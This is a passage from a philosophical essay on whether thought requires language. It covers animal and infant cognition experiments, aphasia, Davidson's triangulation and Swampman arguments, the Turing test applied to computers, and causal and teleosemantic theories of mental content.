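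Looking times also provide the main evidence that infants understand other people's mistakes. Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon (2005) showed fifteen-month-olds a woman hiding a toy in one of two boxes. The toy then moved to the other box while she could not see it. The infants looked longer when she reached into the box where the toy really was, as though they expected her to reach where she had left it. Roskies thinks the best explanation is that they attributed a mental state to the woman and used it to predict what she would do. But later attempts to repeat infant false-belief results have had mixed success, so these results are weak evidence against Davidson's argument.

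Apes keep track of what others can see. Low-ranking chimpanzees go for food when a dominant male can't see it and hold back when he can. In *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016) tested whether apes can also predict a mistake. They showed chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans films in which a person saw something go into one of two hiding places but did not see it leave. An eye tracker recorded where the apes looked as the person came back to search. In one experiment, 20 of the 30 apes that looked at either hiding place looked first at the one where the person wrongly thought the thing was. In another, 17 of 22 did. The first result could easily be luck, but the second is much less likely to be. The apes might still have relied on a simple rule, such as that people search where they last saw something.

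Townrow and Krupenye (2025) tested only three bonobos in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*. Each bonobo watched someone hide a treat under a cup while its human partner either could or could not see. The partner then waited before searching. The bonobos pointed to the right cup sooner and more often when the partner had not seen where the treat went.

This is impressive, but a partner who has no idea where the treat is has not made a mistake. *Awareness of Belief* considers whether someone could know about conflicting beliefs without understanding that one of them is false. In its example, Tom thinks it isn't raining and is aware that Molly thinks it is. Perhaps Tom can't understand that one of them must be wrong, and regards their beliefs as we regard a taste for olives, which one person can have and another lack without either being mistaken. Davidson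 would deny that this is possible, because he thought anyone aware of a belief understands that it can be false. On his view, an animal that only keeps track of who has seen what does not yet have the concept of belief.

### Chimpanzees that change their minds

Some experiments test whether chimpanzees can question their own beliefs, as the man at the ticket machine did when he realised he had been wrong. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong* (Jones and Call, 2024) reports an experiment in which chimpanzees chose between two cups, one of which hid food, and could then exchange their choice for a smaller but certain reward. They accepted the smaller reward more often when they had not been able to see where the food went. The number of hiding places made the same kind of difference when they could never see the food go in, so the result did not depend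 on whether they had seen it. In two further experiments, the chimpanzees found out about the cup they had not chosen and adjusted their choices to what they learned.

Jones and Call conclude that chimpanzees recognise that their guesses may be wrong. A sceptic could say that a chimpanzee with only a weak expectation of food will prefer a guaranteed reward. Someone can be unsure whether it will rain without thinking about her own beliefs, and perhaps the chimpanzees were unsure about the cups in this way.

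Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, gave chimpanzees conflicting evidence about where food was. According to Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds*, they ran five experiments at a sanctuary in Uganda, with 15 to 23 animals in each group. Each chimpanzee chose a container after one clue, then got a second clue and could choose again. In the first experiment, seeing the food was a strong clue and hearing it rattle was a weak one. The chimpanzees kept their original choice when the evidence for the alternative was weaker and switched when it was stronger, as a formal model of rational belief revision predicts.

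The most interesting clues undermined earlier evidence without pointing to a different answer. Philosophers say that such clues undercut the evidence rather than override it. Suppose a witness says that a thief had a beard. A photograph of the thief with a bare chin would override her evidence by showing that she was wrong. Learning that she wasn't wearing her glasses would undercut it, because that would remove the reason for believing her without showing that the thief had no beard.

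An abstract from the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology's conference, ESPP (2026), describes how experimenters tested this with chimpanzees. A chimpanzee saw food through blurry glass and chose that location. The experimenter then revealed either a clear screen or a screen with a picture of an apple stuck to it, in which case the chimpanzee might have seen only the picture. In a version with sound, the chimpanzee chose a location after hearing a rattle, and the experimenter then revealed either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which could not. The chimpanzees were significantly more likely to switch their choice when the picture or the stone had undercut their evidence.

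Schleihauf told ScienceAlert that this is evidence that chimpanzees are aware of why they hold their beliefs. They may be, but they could also have been thinking only about the glass and the food. A chimpanzee could think that the apple shape was only a picture, so there may be no apple there. Like the woman's thought about her pantry, that is not a thought about beliefs. Other animals seem to find such evidence harder to use. The 2025 study *Nonverbal Rationality?* found that dogs, pigs and two-year-old children responded to unreliability unselectively, though to different degrees, instead of distrusting only the source that had proved unreliable. Two-year-olds have beliefs if anyone does, which suggests that the ability to judge one's evidence is separate from the ability to have beliefs.

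The chimpanzee results are a problem for Davidson whichever explanation is right. If the chimpanzees understand that they had a bad reason for their choice, they seem to have the concept of belief, and they acquired it without language. If they think only about food and containers, they still form expectations, weigh clues and change their minds. Those are the main things beliefs enable us to do, and the chimpanzees would be doing them without the concept of belief.

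A Davidsonian can insist that nothing has beliefs unless it has the concept of belief. No experiment could refute this, just as none could refute the claim that bachelors are unmarried. But anyone who knows the word "bachelor" accepts that claim, while many people who know the word "belief" deny that believers must have the concept, so the Davidsonian needs to support the insistence. Davidson did so partly by arguing that animal behaviour isn't subtle enough to need explaining by beliefs. That is much harder to maintain when an animal treats a stone and a leaf differently because only the stone could have made the rattle.

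### Thinking after language is lost

Aphasia is a loss of language after brain damage, often from a stroke. Varley and Siegal (2000), in *Evidence for cognition without grammar*, studied a man with aphasia so severe that he could no longer use or understand grammatical sentences. He still passed tests of causal reasoning and false belief, so he could evidently work out that another person was mistaken.

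Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, combine cases like his with evidence from brain scans. A network of areas, usually in the left half of the brain, is active when people understand or produce sentences but largely inactive when they do arithmetic, solve logic problems or consider what someone else is thinking. Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that we use language mainly to share thoughts and do not need it to have them.

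This is strong evidence against the idea that thinking is silent talking, but Davidson rejected that idea as well. He could also reply that the man with aphasia had talked to people for years before he fell ill, and had learned from this what it is to be wrong. The language network could be essential for learning to think, yet inactive during much of the thinking a person does later.

The case does require a change to what Davidson wrote. He said that a thinker must be *able* to interpret the speech of others, and a man with severe aphasia has lost most of that ability but still thinks. The natural repair is to say that a thinker must have had a language at some time, which is reasonable and fits Davidson's remark that "the possibility of thought comes with company". But after this change, adults who have lost their language can't show us whether thought requires it. We would need to study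 creatures that never had one, so the results from infants and apes matter more.

### Positions in between

Some philosophers hold that thought does not depend on public language. Fodor, for example, believed that thinking takes place in an inner language of thought. Roskies points out that if Fodor was right, animals might have such a language even though they never speak or understand a word.

Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, takes a position between Fodor's and Davidson's. She agrees with Davidson that an animal can act for reasons only if it meets some holistic requirement and can make mistakes. But she denies that it must be able to use whatever it knows in any kind of reasoning, as people often can. Someone who learns that oaks burn can use the fact when she buys firewood, insures a house or writes a poem. An animal may be able to act for reasons in only one setting. A monkey might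 use its knowledge of who outranks whom to decide which monkeys to avoid, yet be unable to reason in the same way about which of three branches is longest. Hurley says such animals occupy "islands of practical rationality". Chasing cats might be one such island for Malcolm's dog, which could be wrong about the oak without having any view on how old the tree is.

On this kind of view, language extends thought rather than making it possible. Roskies mentions chimpanzees that learned symbols for "same" and "different" and could then match one relation with another. Given two identical cups, they could choose two identical shoes over a shoe and a ball. Chimpanzees without the training failed such tasks. The symbols apparently helped the trained chimpanzees think about sameness itself, as well as about things that are the same.

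Belief may be another abstract concept that is hard to grasp without a word for it. Roskies allows that thinking of others as having beliefs, in a fairly demanding sense, may require language or something like it. If so, Malcolm's dog could not think that its owner has a false belief about the cat. The dog could still have a false belief itself, unless Davidson was right that every believer needs the concept of belief.

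## Triangulation, Swampman and Davidson's verdict on computers

In "Rational Animals", Davidson imagined a man bolted to the earth who can see which direction a tree is in but can't work out how far away it is. If the man were free to move, he could take the tree's direction from two places, measure the distance between them and calculate the distance to the tree, as surveyors do when they triangulate. Davidson compared two speakers to these two places. Each has a separate view of the same object, and language corresponds to the measured line between them. In several essays of the early 1990s, he developed the analogy into an argument that a creature that had never communicated with another could not think about anything.

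### What is a thought about a cow about?

Davidson was an externalist, which means he thought the content of a thought depends partly on things outside the thinker. In the simplest cases, it depends on what has typically caused similar thoughts. Cows have typically caused a farmer to think "There's a cow", so when a horse in the fog causes her to think it, her thought is still about a cow, and is mistaken.

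But the cow is only one link in the chain of causes behind the farmer's thought. Cattle evolved, the cow's parents produced it, and light bounced off it and stimulated the farmer's eyes. Davidson therefore had to explain why her thought is about the cow rather than any of these other causes. Verheggen (2020), in *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Alexander Miller*, calls this the distance problem.

The same question arises for a dog that has learned to salivate when a bell rings. The dog would also salivate if someone made the air vibrate in the same way without a bell, or stimulated the right nerves in its ears. The nerves would seem the best single choice of cause, since they are active every time. Davidson thought that we pick the bell because ringing bells are what *we* notice and group together. In his view, if we consider the dog by itself, there is no right answer to discover.

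He also had to explain what gives a creature the idea of being right or wrong. Suppose an animal that has always lived alone makes a certain noise whenever it sees a cow, and one foggy evening it makes the same noise at a horse. It may have made a mistake, or the noise may always have been a response to large animals. Its past behaviour fits both descriptions, and it has no companion whose reaction could make it reconsider.

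### A child, a teacher and a table

Davidson's answer to both problems starts with a child learning a word. The child babbles, happens to say something like "table" near a table, and gets a smile from the teacher. After enough repetitions, the child says "table" whenever a table is nearby.

This works only because the child and the teacher sort things in similar ways. The child responds similarly to each table, and the teacher finds both the tables and the child's attempts at the word alike, so she knows when to smile. If the child grouped tables with dogs because both have four legs, its use of the word would seem random to her. Davidson concluded that a speaker needs other creatures that are similar enough to it.

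We can draw one line from the child towards whatever causes it to say "table", and another from the teacher towards whatever causes her to expect the word. The lines start at different eyes and pass through different light, but they meet at the table. Davidson takes this shared cause to be what the child is responding to. A third line completes the triangle by joining the child and the teacher, who also respond to each other.

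Ludwig (2020), in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, gives the example of two lions chasing the same gazelle. Each responds to the gazelle and to what the other lion does, which doesn't yet require thought. Davidson called this kind of triangulation primitive. He thought it was necessary for having thoughts, because it gives us a reason to say the lions are responding to a gazelle and not to what happens in their own eyes. It isn't sufficient, because it doesn't give either lion the concept of a gazelle.

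Linguistic triangulation also requires each creature to know that the other has the same object in mind. Davidson thought they could know this only by communicating. Once they can talk, they can disagree about whether a large box is a table, and so show that they understand that a belief can be mistaken, as people do when they disagree about whether a bakery is open.

The two speakers don't have to use the same words. Davidson pointed out that a person who spoke only Sherpa and a person who spoke only English could still come to understand each other. But he held that a Robinson Crusoe who had never communicated with anyone could not have a language, and therefore could not have thoughts.

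### Does a second speaker help?

Triangulation seems to solve the distance problem by finding the one cause that two people share. Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, objects that they always share more than one. Suppose two people watching the news on television gasp at the same moment. The picture on the screen made them both gasp, but so did the signal in the cable, the broadcast from the studio and the flood the reporter was describing. Observing the two people every night would not single out one cause, because the cable and the studio are involved every night.

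Davidson suggested choosing the nearest common cause, but Ludwig notes that in this case it would be the light just in front of the screen, which is not what the viewers are gasping at. A second person rules out causes that affect only one viewer, such as the stimulation of that viewer's eyes, but everything from the screen back to the flood remains a candidate.

It is also unclear which feature of the cause matters. A child who says "table" in front of a brown table might be responding to its color, its flatness, its height or the fact that it is furniture. Verheggen calls this the aspect problem. Davidson answered that we sort causes by what we find similar. Ludwig objects that this relies on facts about our own minds, whereas Davidson wanted an interpreter to work out what someone thinks from evidence that does not presuppose any thoughts. Davidson's answer also assumes that the other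 creature finds the same things similar. That is reasonable for other people, but some animals can detect magnetic fields, and a thinker with such a sense might sort the world quite differently.

Verheggen was once sceptical too. In *Davidson's second person* (1997), she argued that Davidson had not shown that language must be social, although he had provided much of what a successful argument would need. She later developed such an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

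1. A creature's responses could always be responses to any of several aspects of its surroundings, and the causes alone do not settle which.
2. So the creature must help to settle this itself, by treating some causes as alike and others as different.
3. To do that, it must distinguish between what seems alike to it and what is alike, which requires the idea of objective truth.
4. A creature that has always been alone cannot have this idea, because whatever seems right to it will count as right.
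5. Two speakers can have it, because they can disagree and then settle the matter in a way that does not depend on what either of them happens to say.

This explains why a believer must have a grasp of error, which Davidson's argument about the missing coin did not. On Verheggen's account, a creature's thoughts would have no definite content without that grasp.

The argument is weakest in its claim that a solitary creature could not discover its own mistakes. Verheggen considers a woman who has always been alone, and who returns to a blackberry bush and finds no berries on it. She might conclude that the berries have gone, or that she took a wrong turn and this is a different bush. Verheggen says that whichever conclusion the woman reaches will be right as far as she is concerned. If she had a companion who disagreed, they would have to work out together which conclusion was right.

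But Ludwig points out that a wrong conclusion has consequences even for someone who is alone. If the woman decides that she took a wrong turn, she may spend all afternoon looking for a bush she has already found. In a simpler case from his earlier paper, someone sees what looks like a man standing on a hillside, walks closer and finds a small withered tree. She has had two views of the same thing at different times, and she can make sense of them without anyone else's help by supposing that she was wrong. Two people could also agree that the tree was a man and be wrong. They would discover their mistake by looking again, which one person can do alone.

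### Does the triangle presuppose thought?

Ludwig also accuses Verheggen of assuming what she is trying to explain. Two people who disagree about a bush already have thoughts about it and understand that one of them must be wrong. If we allow them this at the start, he sees no reason to deny it to the woman on her own. To explain what the second person adds, we would have to describe the pair's behaviour without assuming that they think, and then find something in it that a solitary creature's behaviour lacks.

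Verheggen replies that her argument is a reductio, which assumes a claim in order to show that it leads to a contradiction. She assumes that the solitary woman has thoughts, argues that the woman could not have the idea of objective truth, and concludes that the woman has no thoughts after all. Granting thoughts to the pair leads to no such contradiction. Verheggen adds that Davidson never claimed to explain thought in terms that do not involve it. In her view, only people who already talk and think can give an account of thought, and they have to give it from that standpoint.

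Reading the argument as a reductio answers the charge of circularity, since a reductio may assume what it sets out to refute. But the reductio succeeds only if a solitary creature cannot get the idea of error, and the example of the withered tree suggests that it can. On this reading, triangulation also explains less than it first seemed to. At most it shows that thought, the idea of error and communication occur together, but not how a creature with none of them could acquire all three.

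Ludwig finds another circularity in the argument's assumption that something other than thought must determine what our thoughts are about. Davidson assumed this because he took meaning to be public, but that reason applies to thought only if thought requires language, which is what he wanted to prove. Verheggen answers that philosophers should not be too quick to treat it as a brute fact that thoughts are about things. That is a good reason to look for an explanation, but it doesn't guarantee that there is one.

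### A copy with no past

Davidson's externalism has a consequence that many people find incredible. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where the rivers and lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but is a different substance. Someone on Earth and her exact double on Twin Earth learn the word "water" from the liquid around them. According to Putnam, they mean different things by the word, though nothing inside them accounts for the difference.

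In "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987), Davidson imagined a creature with no history at all. He is standing in a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, which Davidson called Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in what sounds like English, moves into his house and seems to write articles about radical interpretation, and nobody notices any difference.

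Davidson insisted that there is one. Swampman cannot *re*cognise the friends, because he has never met them, or remember the house, because he has never been there. He did not learn the sound "house" from houses, so it does not mean house when he makes it. Davidson went further, saying he did not see how Swampman could mean anything by his sounds or have any thoughts.

Davidson's point about memory and recognition is hard to deny. Remembering a house requires having come across it, just as a foot-shaped hollow in the sand is a footprint only if a foot made it. So whether something is a memory can depend on the past, even if nothing in the present reveals the difference. But it does not follow that Swampman has no thoughts at all. He might be unable to remember Davidson's house and still be able to think that something in front of him is red.

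In a footnote, Davidson explained that an object created by accident or by design could think, and that Swampman "simply needs time" to acquire a causal history, though he did not say how much. After a year of living in houses, Swampman would say "house" exactly as he did on his first day, and he would still have started doing so because of the lightning. If a year among houses can give the word its meaning, then a causal history can give a word meaning even if the speaker did not learn the word through it.

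The Swampman argument also applies to machines. Suppose a robot has spent ten years learning from people and objects, and a freak accident then produces a perfect copy of it. If Davidson is right, the original may have thoughts, but the copy cannot have any yet, even though it would pass every test the original passes.

If an engineer copied the robot on purpose, the case would be less clear, because the copy would owe its abilities to the robot's ten years of learning. In "Representation and Interpretation", Davidson imagined someone building an exact copy of a real person and remarked that the builder might have no idea what the copy was thinking, which seems to allow that it would be thinking something. But his discussion of computers shows he also thought that a maker's history does not automatically count as the machine's own.

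### What typed answers can't show

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer that she cannot see, and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that within about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling them apart correctly after five minutes.

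Davidson thought Turing was probably right about this, but he was more interested in what the game could show about thought. In "Turing's Test" (1990), he pointed out that even a pebble might get a respectable score, because the interrogator might take its silence for that of a stubborn person. Akoğlan (2024), in *Dil, Düşünce ve Turing*, describes a chatbot, PC Therapist, that fooled five of ten judges at a 1991 contest into thinking it was human. Much of its conversation made no sense, but the judges took this for a playful personality. Because of cases like the pebble, Davidson dropped Turing's contest and asked whether an interrogator could tell from typed answers alone that a single machine was thinking.

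Davidson allowed that the machine's answers might be perfectly grammatical, sensible and apparently knowledgeable about the world. This could not be an accident, so somebody's thought must be responsible for it, but the thought could be the programmer's. Suppose a programmer who knows about dogs writes a program that connects the word "dog" with "animal", "barks" and "four legs". The machine can then produce true sentences about dogs using only connections between words. The sentences mean something to the programmer and to anyone who reads them, but this does not show that they mean anything to the machine.

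The interrogator can't settle the matter by asking more questions, because the answers will only be more words, and she needs to know how the machine's words are connected to things. Davidson's complaint about Turing's test was that the interrogator doesn't see enough of what happens outside the machine, whereas some people complained that the test is behaviourist, meaning that it considers only outward behaviour and ignores what goes on inside.

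Davidson also made an objection based on holism. A computer can tell us that an Alitalia flight leaves Turin for London at 8.30 on Tuesdays, but it doesn't know this, because it doesn't know what a flight is, where Turin is or that Tuesday is a day of the week. He thought that programmers could in principle add all this information, and whatever else a believer needs to know, but that the computer would still need the right connections with the world.

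Davidson did not care what the machine was made of. If he learned that a friend had hatched from an egg, he would still believe the friend could think. If the friend turned out to be made of silicon, he would still consider the friend a person and would change his mind about what people can be made of. He said even reconstituted orange juice would do, as long as it could perform in the same ways as the materials in our bodies.

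### A test Davidson would accept

Davidson's remedy was to require that the interrogator be able to watch the machine interact with objects she can see too, and talk to it about them. If it says "That's a dog", she can check whether there is a dog in the room, then take the dog away and see what the machine says next.

For this to work, the machine must be able to respond to many of the same things she does. It does not need eyes like hers, since blind people can perceive the same objects as sighted people by other means. But its body matters, because big differences in size, movement or perception would make it harder for the two to understand each other. This is why Davidson thought Turing was wrong to separate our physical abilities so sharply from our intellectual ones.

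A machine that always says "That's a dog" in front of dogs might still not mean anything by it. Engineers could have built it to say this using a camera and a program, although it had never encountered a dog before. Davidson supported this with an example based on Putnam's work. Suppose a man learned the word "dog" from creatures that look exactly like dogs but aren't, which Davidson called "cogs". When he finally meets a dog and says "That's a dog", he is wrong, because his word means cog. The machine has encountered neither dogs nor cogs, so Davidson saw no reason to think its word means anything.

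The example does not quite support that conclusion. The man's history determines which of two things his word means, but this does not show that a word without a history means nothing. The machine's camera connects its word to dogs now, and some philosophers hold that a suitable connection of this kind is enough for meaning, without a second speaker or a history of learning.

On Davidson's view, the interrogator must also find out about the machine's past. She can safely assume that a person learned the word "dog" from dogs or from people who knew about them, but she can't assume this about a machine. If nobody tells her its history, she has to watch it long enough to see some of that history happen. She might show it an animal that is new to it, teach it the name, and see whether it uses the name correctly a month later. She must also be able to make sense of most of what it says and does,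 as she would with a person.

A machine that did well in all this could count as thinking. Davidson said he didn't know exactly how much history it would need or how closely it would have to resemble us. He thought it was best to treat thought as a matter of degree, as it is in a growing child. He agreed with Turing that the only test for thought is whether a human interpreter can understand it. Ludwig's point about magnetic senses counts against this test, since there may be thinkers whose view of the world is too unlike ours for us to interpret.

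Akoğlan applies Davidson's criticism to language models and concludes that sophisticated ones challenge but do not overcome it. This may be right about a model that someone knows only through its typed answers. But Davidson objected to the evidence that Turing's test provides, so his objection leaves open whether a chatbot or robot could triangulate with people.

### Does a thinker need a history?

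Ludwig's 2020 paper moves the Swampman story to a desert island. By a quantum fluke, some sand, sea water and coconuts form an exact copy of you, whom Ludwig calls Robin. She behaves as you would if someone had carried you there in your sleep. She builds a shelter, seems disappointed when she finds a bush without berries, and arranges rocks on the beach to spell "HELP". If you visited her, you could talk to her straight away.

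On a second island, Robin appears on one side and a copy of your best friend, Friday, appears on the other. They meet and are soon arguing about which blackberry bush they picked last week. Ludwig asks what the pair has that Robin alone lacks. If some bizarre interpretation fits everything Robin does by herself, and a similar one fits everything Friday does, then both should still fit when the two start talking. So if what Robin does by herself is not enough to give her definite thoughts, adding Friday won't help. Ludwig suggests that Davidson could keep nearly all his other claims if he required only that a thinker be *able* to communicate, not that it has ever done so.

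Verheggen thinks that Ludwig begs the question by describing a solitary creature whose sounds we can interpret at once as English, without explaining how she could have come to have a language. She also argues that nobody could interpret Robin, or Robin and Friday, without interacting with them, because the aspect problem would remain unsolved. But if you landed on the island and Robin said "Thank God, I thought I would be stranded here forever!", you would understand her immediately. It would be odd if that sentence meant nothing then but had a meaning after she had talked to you for a few weeks. Davidson could say that it acquires its meaning gradually, but he would still have to deny that your first exchange with her was really a conversation.

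This is awkward for Davidson because his radical interpreter works out what people think from how they behave in their surroundings. As Ludwig puts it, we check which concepts someone has by looking at what she can do with them, not at how she acquired them. An interpreter who had not heard about the lightning would find in Swampman the same large and mostly rational pattern of beliefs she had found in Davidson. Davidson has to say that she would be mistaken, so successful interpretation is not enough to show that something thinks.

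Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, accepts Putnam's externalism but denies that it supports Davidson's conclusion. He imagines Robo-John, an exact counterpart of a man named John, formed in a sandstorm. Kuczynski agrees that when Robo-John says "Plato was wise", he is not talking about Plato, because he has no causal connection with Plato. He also agrees that answering questions well is not enough to make a machine a thinker. But he objects that missing causal connections deprive Robo-John only of some concepts, not of the ability to think. In his view, a brain kept alive in a vat could still dream, and a copy of Einstein's brain would surely not be stupid.

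Kuczynski adds that we can often remove particular objects from a thought and still have a thought. Someone who sees a cat called Toonces chasing a dog called Fido also grasps that a creature with pointy ears is chasing a creature with floppy ears. This second thought is not about Toonces or Fido, so having it does not require a connection with either. Davidson would answer that the concepts of an ear and of chasing also get their content from past causes. Kuczynski doubts this. He thinks that knowing what legs do, for example, is enough to have the concept of a leg, and that a creature could know this without ever having come across one.

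If Davidson is right about every concept, Kuczynski would respond by giving up the idea that intelligence consists in seeing how propositions bear on each other. Einstein's copy would then be intelligent without grasping any propositions. But descriptive thoughts are true or false, so something that grasped no propositions would have no descriptive thoughts. On this reply, Swampman would be intelligent but would have no descriptive thoughts.

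Many people still find it obvious that Swampman thinks. They may be imagining what it is like to be him, feeling the cold swamp and picturing home. If consciousness depends only on how a body is built, he would have these experiences, but having them is not the same as having a thought about a house. A better reason to believe he has thoughts is that they would explain what he does. If a neighbour shouts that the house is on fire, Swampman will run home and reach for the telephone, and the obvious explanation is that he believes the house is burning. Davidson's warning about the heat-seeking missile hardly applies here, because Swampman's behaviour is exactly as varied as Davidson's own.

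This objection also applies to anyone else who thinks content comes from history. Ruth Millikan explains what a state represents by its function, which comes from a history of selection or learning. Swampman has no such history. In *On Swampkinds*, Millikan (2014) discusses Davidson's story alongside a similar one, in which molecules come together by cosmic accident. Her account does not require a second speaker, so rejecting triangulation would not be enough to show that Swampman thinks.

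## Causal theories of content that do not require language

Causal theorists hold that the right causal connection to a thing is enough for a state to be about that thing, whereas Davidson held that other beliefs and a second speaker are also needed. The causal theorists' best general reason is that thinking seems to be older than talking. Animals were finding food and avoiding predators long before any animal had a language, and many of them live alone. The theory nevertheless began as an account of words, and its founders gave speakers an important part in it.

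### Names and "water"

In his 1970 lectures, published as *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke argued against the view, once held by many philosophers, that a name refers to whatever fits the descriptions a speaker associates with it. Suppose a student's only belief about the logician Kurt Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that a man called Schmidt found the proof, and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript and took the credit. If the description determined the reference, the student would be talking about Schmidt when she used the name "Gödel". But she is talking about Gödel, and her belief about him is false.

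Kripke instead described a name as passing from speaker to speaker, starting with the parents who name a baby and the friends who pick the name up from them. The student refers to Gödel because her use of his name goes back to him through such a chain and she meant to use it as her teacher did. She can do this while knowing almost nothing about him. Davidson could reply that she still has many true beliefs about people and proofs, so the example does not refute holism. But it does show that a causal connection can pick out a man when the speaker's beliefs about him would pick out somebody else.

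Putnam's Twin Earth makes a similar point about kinds of thing. He set part of the story in 1750, when people on Earth and Twin Earth would have described what they called "water" in the same way, and chemists on neither planet could have told the two liquids apart. He held that "water" applies to whatever has the same underlying nature as the samples around the speaker, so the descriptions did not settle what the word referred to. A woman from Earth who called the liquid in a Twin Earth lake "water" would have been wrong, though nobody at the time could have detected the mistake.

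Other people matter more in another of Putnam's examples. He could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because he relied on people who could. Both philosophers thus explained reference partly by how speakers depend on each other. But someone at the start of each chain must have contact with the baby, the liquid or the tree, and it is not obvious that this contact requires another person.

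### A machine that talks about apples

Putnam later applied these ideas to machines. *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) begins with an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill, and its trail does not depict him, however closely it resembles him. Putnam thought words could resemble meaningful speech by accident too.

Putnam then imagined a computer that plays Turing's game so well that nobody can tell it from a person. It can praise the scenery of New England at length, but it has no eyes or hands and could not recognise an apple or a cow. People who talk about apples have what he called language entry rules, which take them from seeing an apple to saying "I see an apple", and language exit rules, which take them from saying "I'm going to buy some apples" to setting off for the shop. The computer has only rules that lead from sentences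 to sentences. Two such computers could play the game successfully with each other forever, even if the rest of the world disappeared.

Putnam recognised that apples had some causal influence on the computer's sentences, because the programmers had seen apples. He thought this connection was too weak for the sentences to refer to apples, mainly because the computer would carry on in the same way if all apples ceased to exist.

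A prisoner in a windowless cell would also keep using the word "apple" in her letters after the last apple had rotted, and the word would still refer to apples. Putnam could answer that she would recognise an apple if a guard brought her one. But nobody alive could recognise Plato, and people still refer to him. Putnam's argument is more convincing as a claim about a whole vocabulary. We can connect "Plato" to words such as "man" and "book", which we apply to things we see, whereas none of the computer's words has an entry or exit rule.

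Davidson made a similar complaint about a program that links "dog" only with words like "barks". Putnam's remedy is less demanding, because entry and exit rules do not require a second speaker. An animal that sees an apple and reaches for it already connects perception to action without words.

### The problem of error

To explain what such an animal's inner states are about, causal theorists start with what philosophers call natural meaning, the sense in which smoke means fire and twelve rings in a stump mean that the tree lived for twelve years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out that natural meaning cannot be false. If there was no fire, the smoke did not mean fire. Thoughts can be false, so a causal theory has to explain how a state can be about something that is not there.

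Imagine a kitchen robot with a camera and an arm. When it sees a cup, an internal state called C switches on, and the arm puts the cup under a spout and pours tea. Sometimes a shallow bowl seen from the side in poor light also switches C on, and the tea runs over the rim. We would naturally say that the robot mistook the bowl for a cup.

The simplest causal theory can't explain why the robot was wrong. On this theory, which Fodor called the crude causal theory, a state is about whatever reliably causes it. *Covariance II*, a chapter on Fodor's views, gives two immediate problems: some things other than cats cause thoughts of cats, and not all cats cause them. The bowl is an example of the first problem, which is the harder one. If bowls as well as cups cause C, then C seems to be about cups-or-bowls, and the robot was right. Any mistake could become a correct response if its cause were added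 to the list. Fodor named this the disjunction problem, because logicians call an "or" statement a disjunction.

C has other unwanted causes besides bowls. A power surge might switch it on, and a certain pattern of light falls on the camera's sensor whenever the robot sees a cup. The light pattern raises the distance problem that Davidson tried to solve with a second speaker.

Dennis Stampe, who did much to start the modern debate in 1977, suggested counting only the causes that operate in normal conditions. In good light, only cups switch C on. Fodor objected that C might mean cup in good light and cup-or-bowl at dusk, and the suggestion gives no reason to think that C's meaning stays the same. It also doesn't exclude the light pattern, which is present in good light too.

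### Dretske on what training does

Fred Dretske's solution relies on functions. The height of the mercury in a thermometer depends on air pressure as well as temperature, so the column could also serve as a pressure gauge. It is a thermometer because its function is to measure temperature, and its reading is wrong when a change in pressure disturbs it. Similarly, as Feser (2010) explains in discussing Dretske, we take a faulty doorbell's ring to mean that someone has pressed the button, even when nobody has. But we gave the doorbell its function, and if all functions came from people's purposes, functions could not explain how people come to have thoughts.

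In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske argued that learning can produce functions without anyone's help. A creature's state indicates a thing, in his sense, if it occurs only when the thing is present, given the conditions in which the creature lives. During learning, rewards and failures can connect a state to a movement *because* of what the state indicates. The state then has the function of indicating that thing, and so represents it.

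Suppose the robot learned to pour by trial and error in good light. Whenever the arm poured into a cup, the tea stayed in and a program strengthened the connection between C and pouring. C now controls the arm because it indicated cups. When a bowl switches C on at dusk, C fails to perform the function it acquired, which is to indicate cups, so the robot has made a mistake.

Fodor objected that learning has no clear end. If the bowl had turned up at dusk on the last day of training, it would have switched C on then too, so perhaps the robot learned to respond to cups-or-bowls. Dretske can't answer that the trainer wanted it to learn about cups, since this would explain the robot's thoughts by the trainer's. But he can reply that the tea would have run over the rim and the connection would have weakened, whatever the trainer wanted. If bowls held tea as well as cups do, nothing in the training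 would favour cups, and it would be reasonable to conclude that C represents things that hold tea.

Some creatures are too simple for this solution. Dretske's example was a marine bacterium that contains tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets guide it down, away from oxygen, which is poisonous to it. A bar magnet held above the water will lead it up to its death. The magnets may have misrepresented where the safe water is, or they may have correctly represented the direction of the magnetic field. Dretske thought any creature with one fixed way of detecting things could be described in the second way. He thought creatures that can detect the same thing in several ways, and learn new ones, were better candidates for misrepresentation. A robot that could recognize cups by sight, touch and sound would be a better candidate than one with a single camera.

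Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that Dretske's attempt to explain representation through correlation and function fails, although he thinks the failure points towards a better theory. One reason for doubt is that useful states are often unreliable. A rabbit that freezes at every rustle will usually be wrong about danger, but may live longer than one that waits to be sure. If its alarm state helped it survive without reliably indicating predators, Dretske's theory has trouble explaining why the state is about predators.

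### Millikan on the users of a state

Millikan's teleosemantic theory avoids this difficulty because it explains a state's content by what the state is used for, not by what usually causes it. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* illustrates the theory with monkeys that have different alarm calls for different predators. They run into the trees at a leopard alarm, look up at an eagle alarm, and look down at a snake alarm. Millikan distinguishes the producer of a call from its consumers, the monkeys that respond to it. The consumers' behaviour determines what the call represents, because the call is true when that behaviour would help them survive. Even if nine out of ten leopard alarms were false, the call would still be about leopards, since running up a tree helps the monkeys survive only when a leopard is coming.

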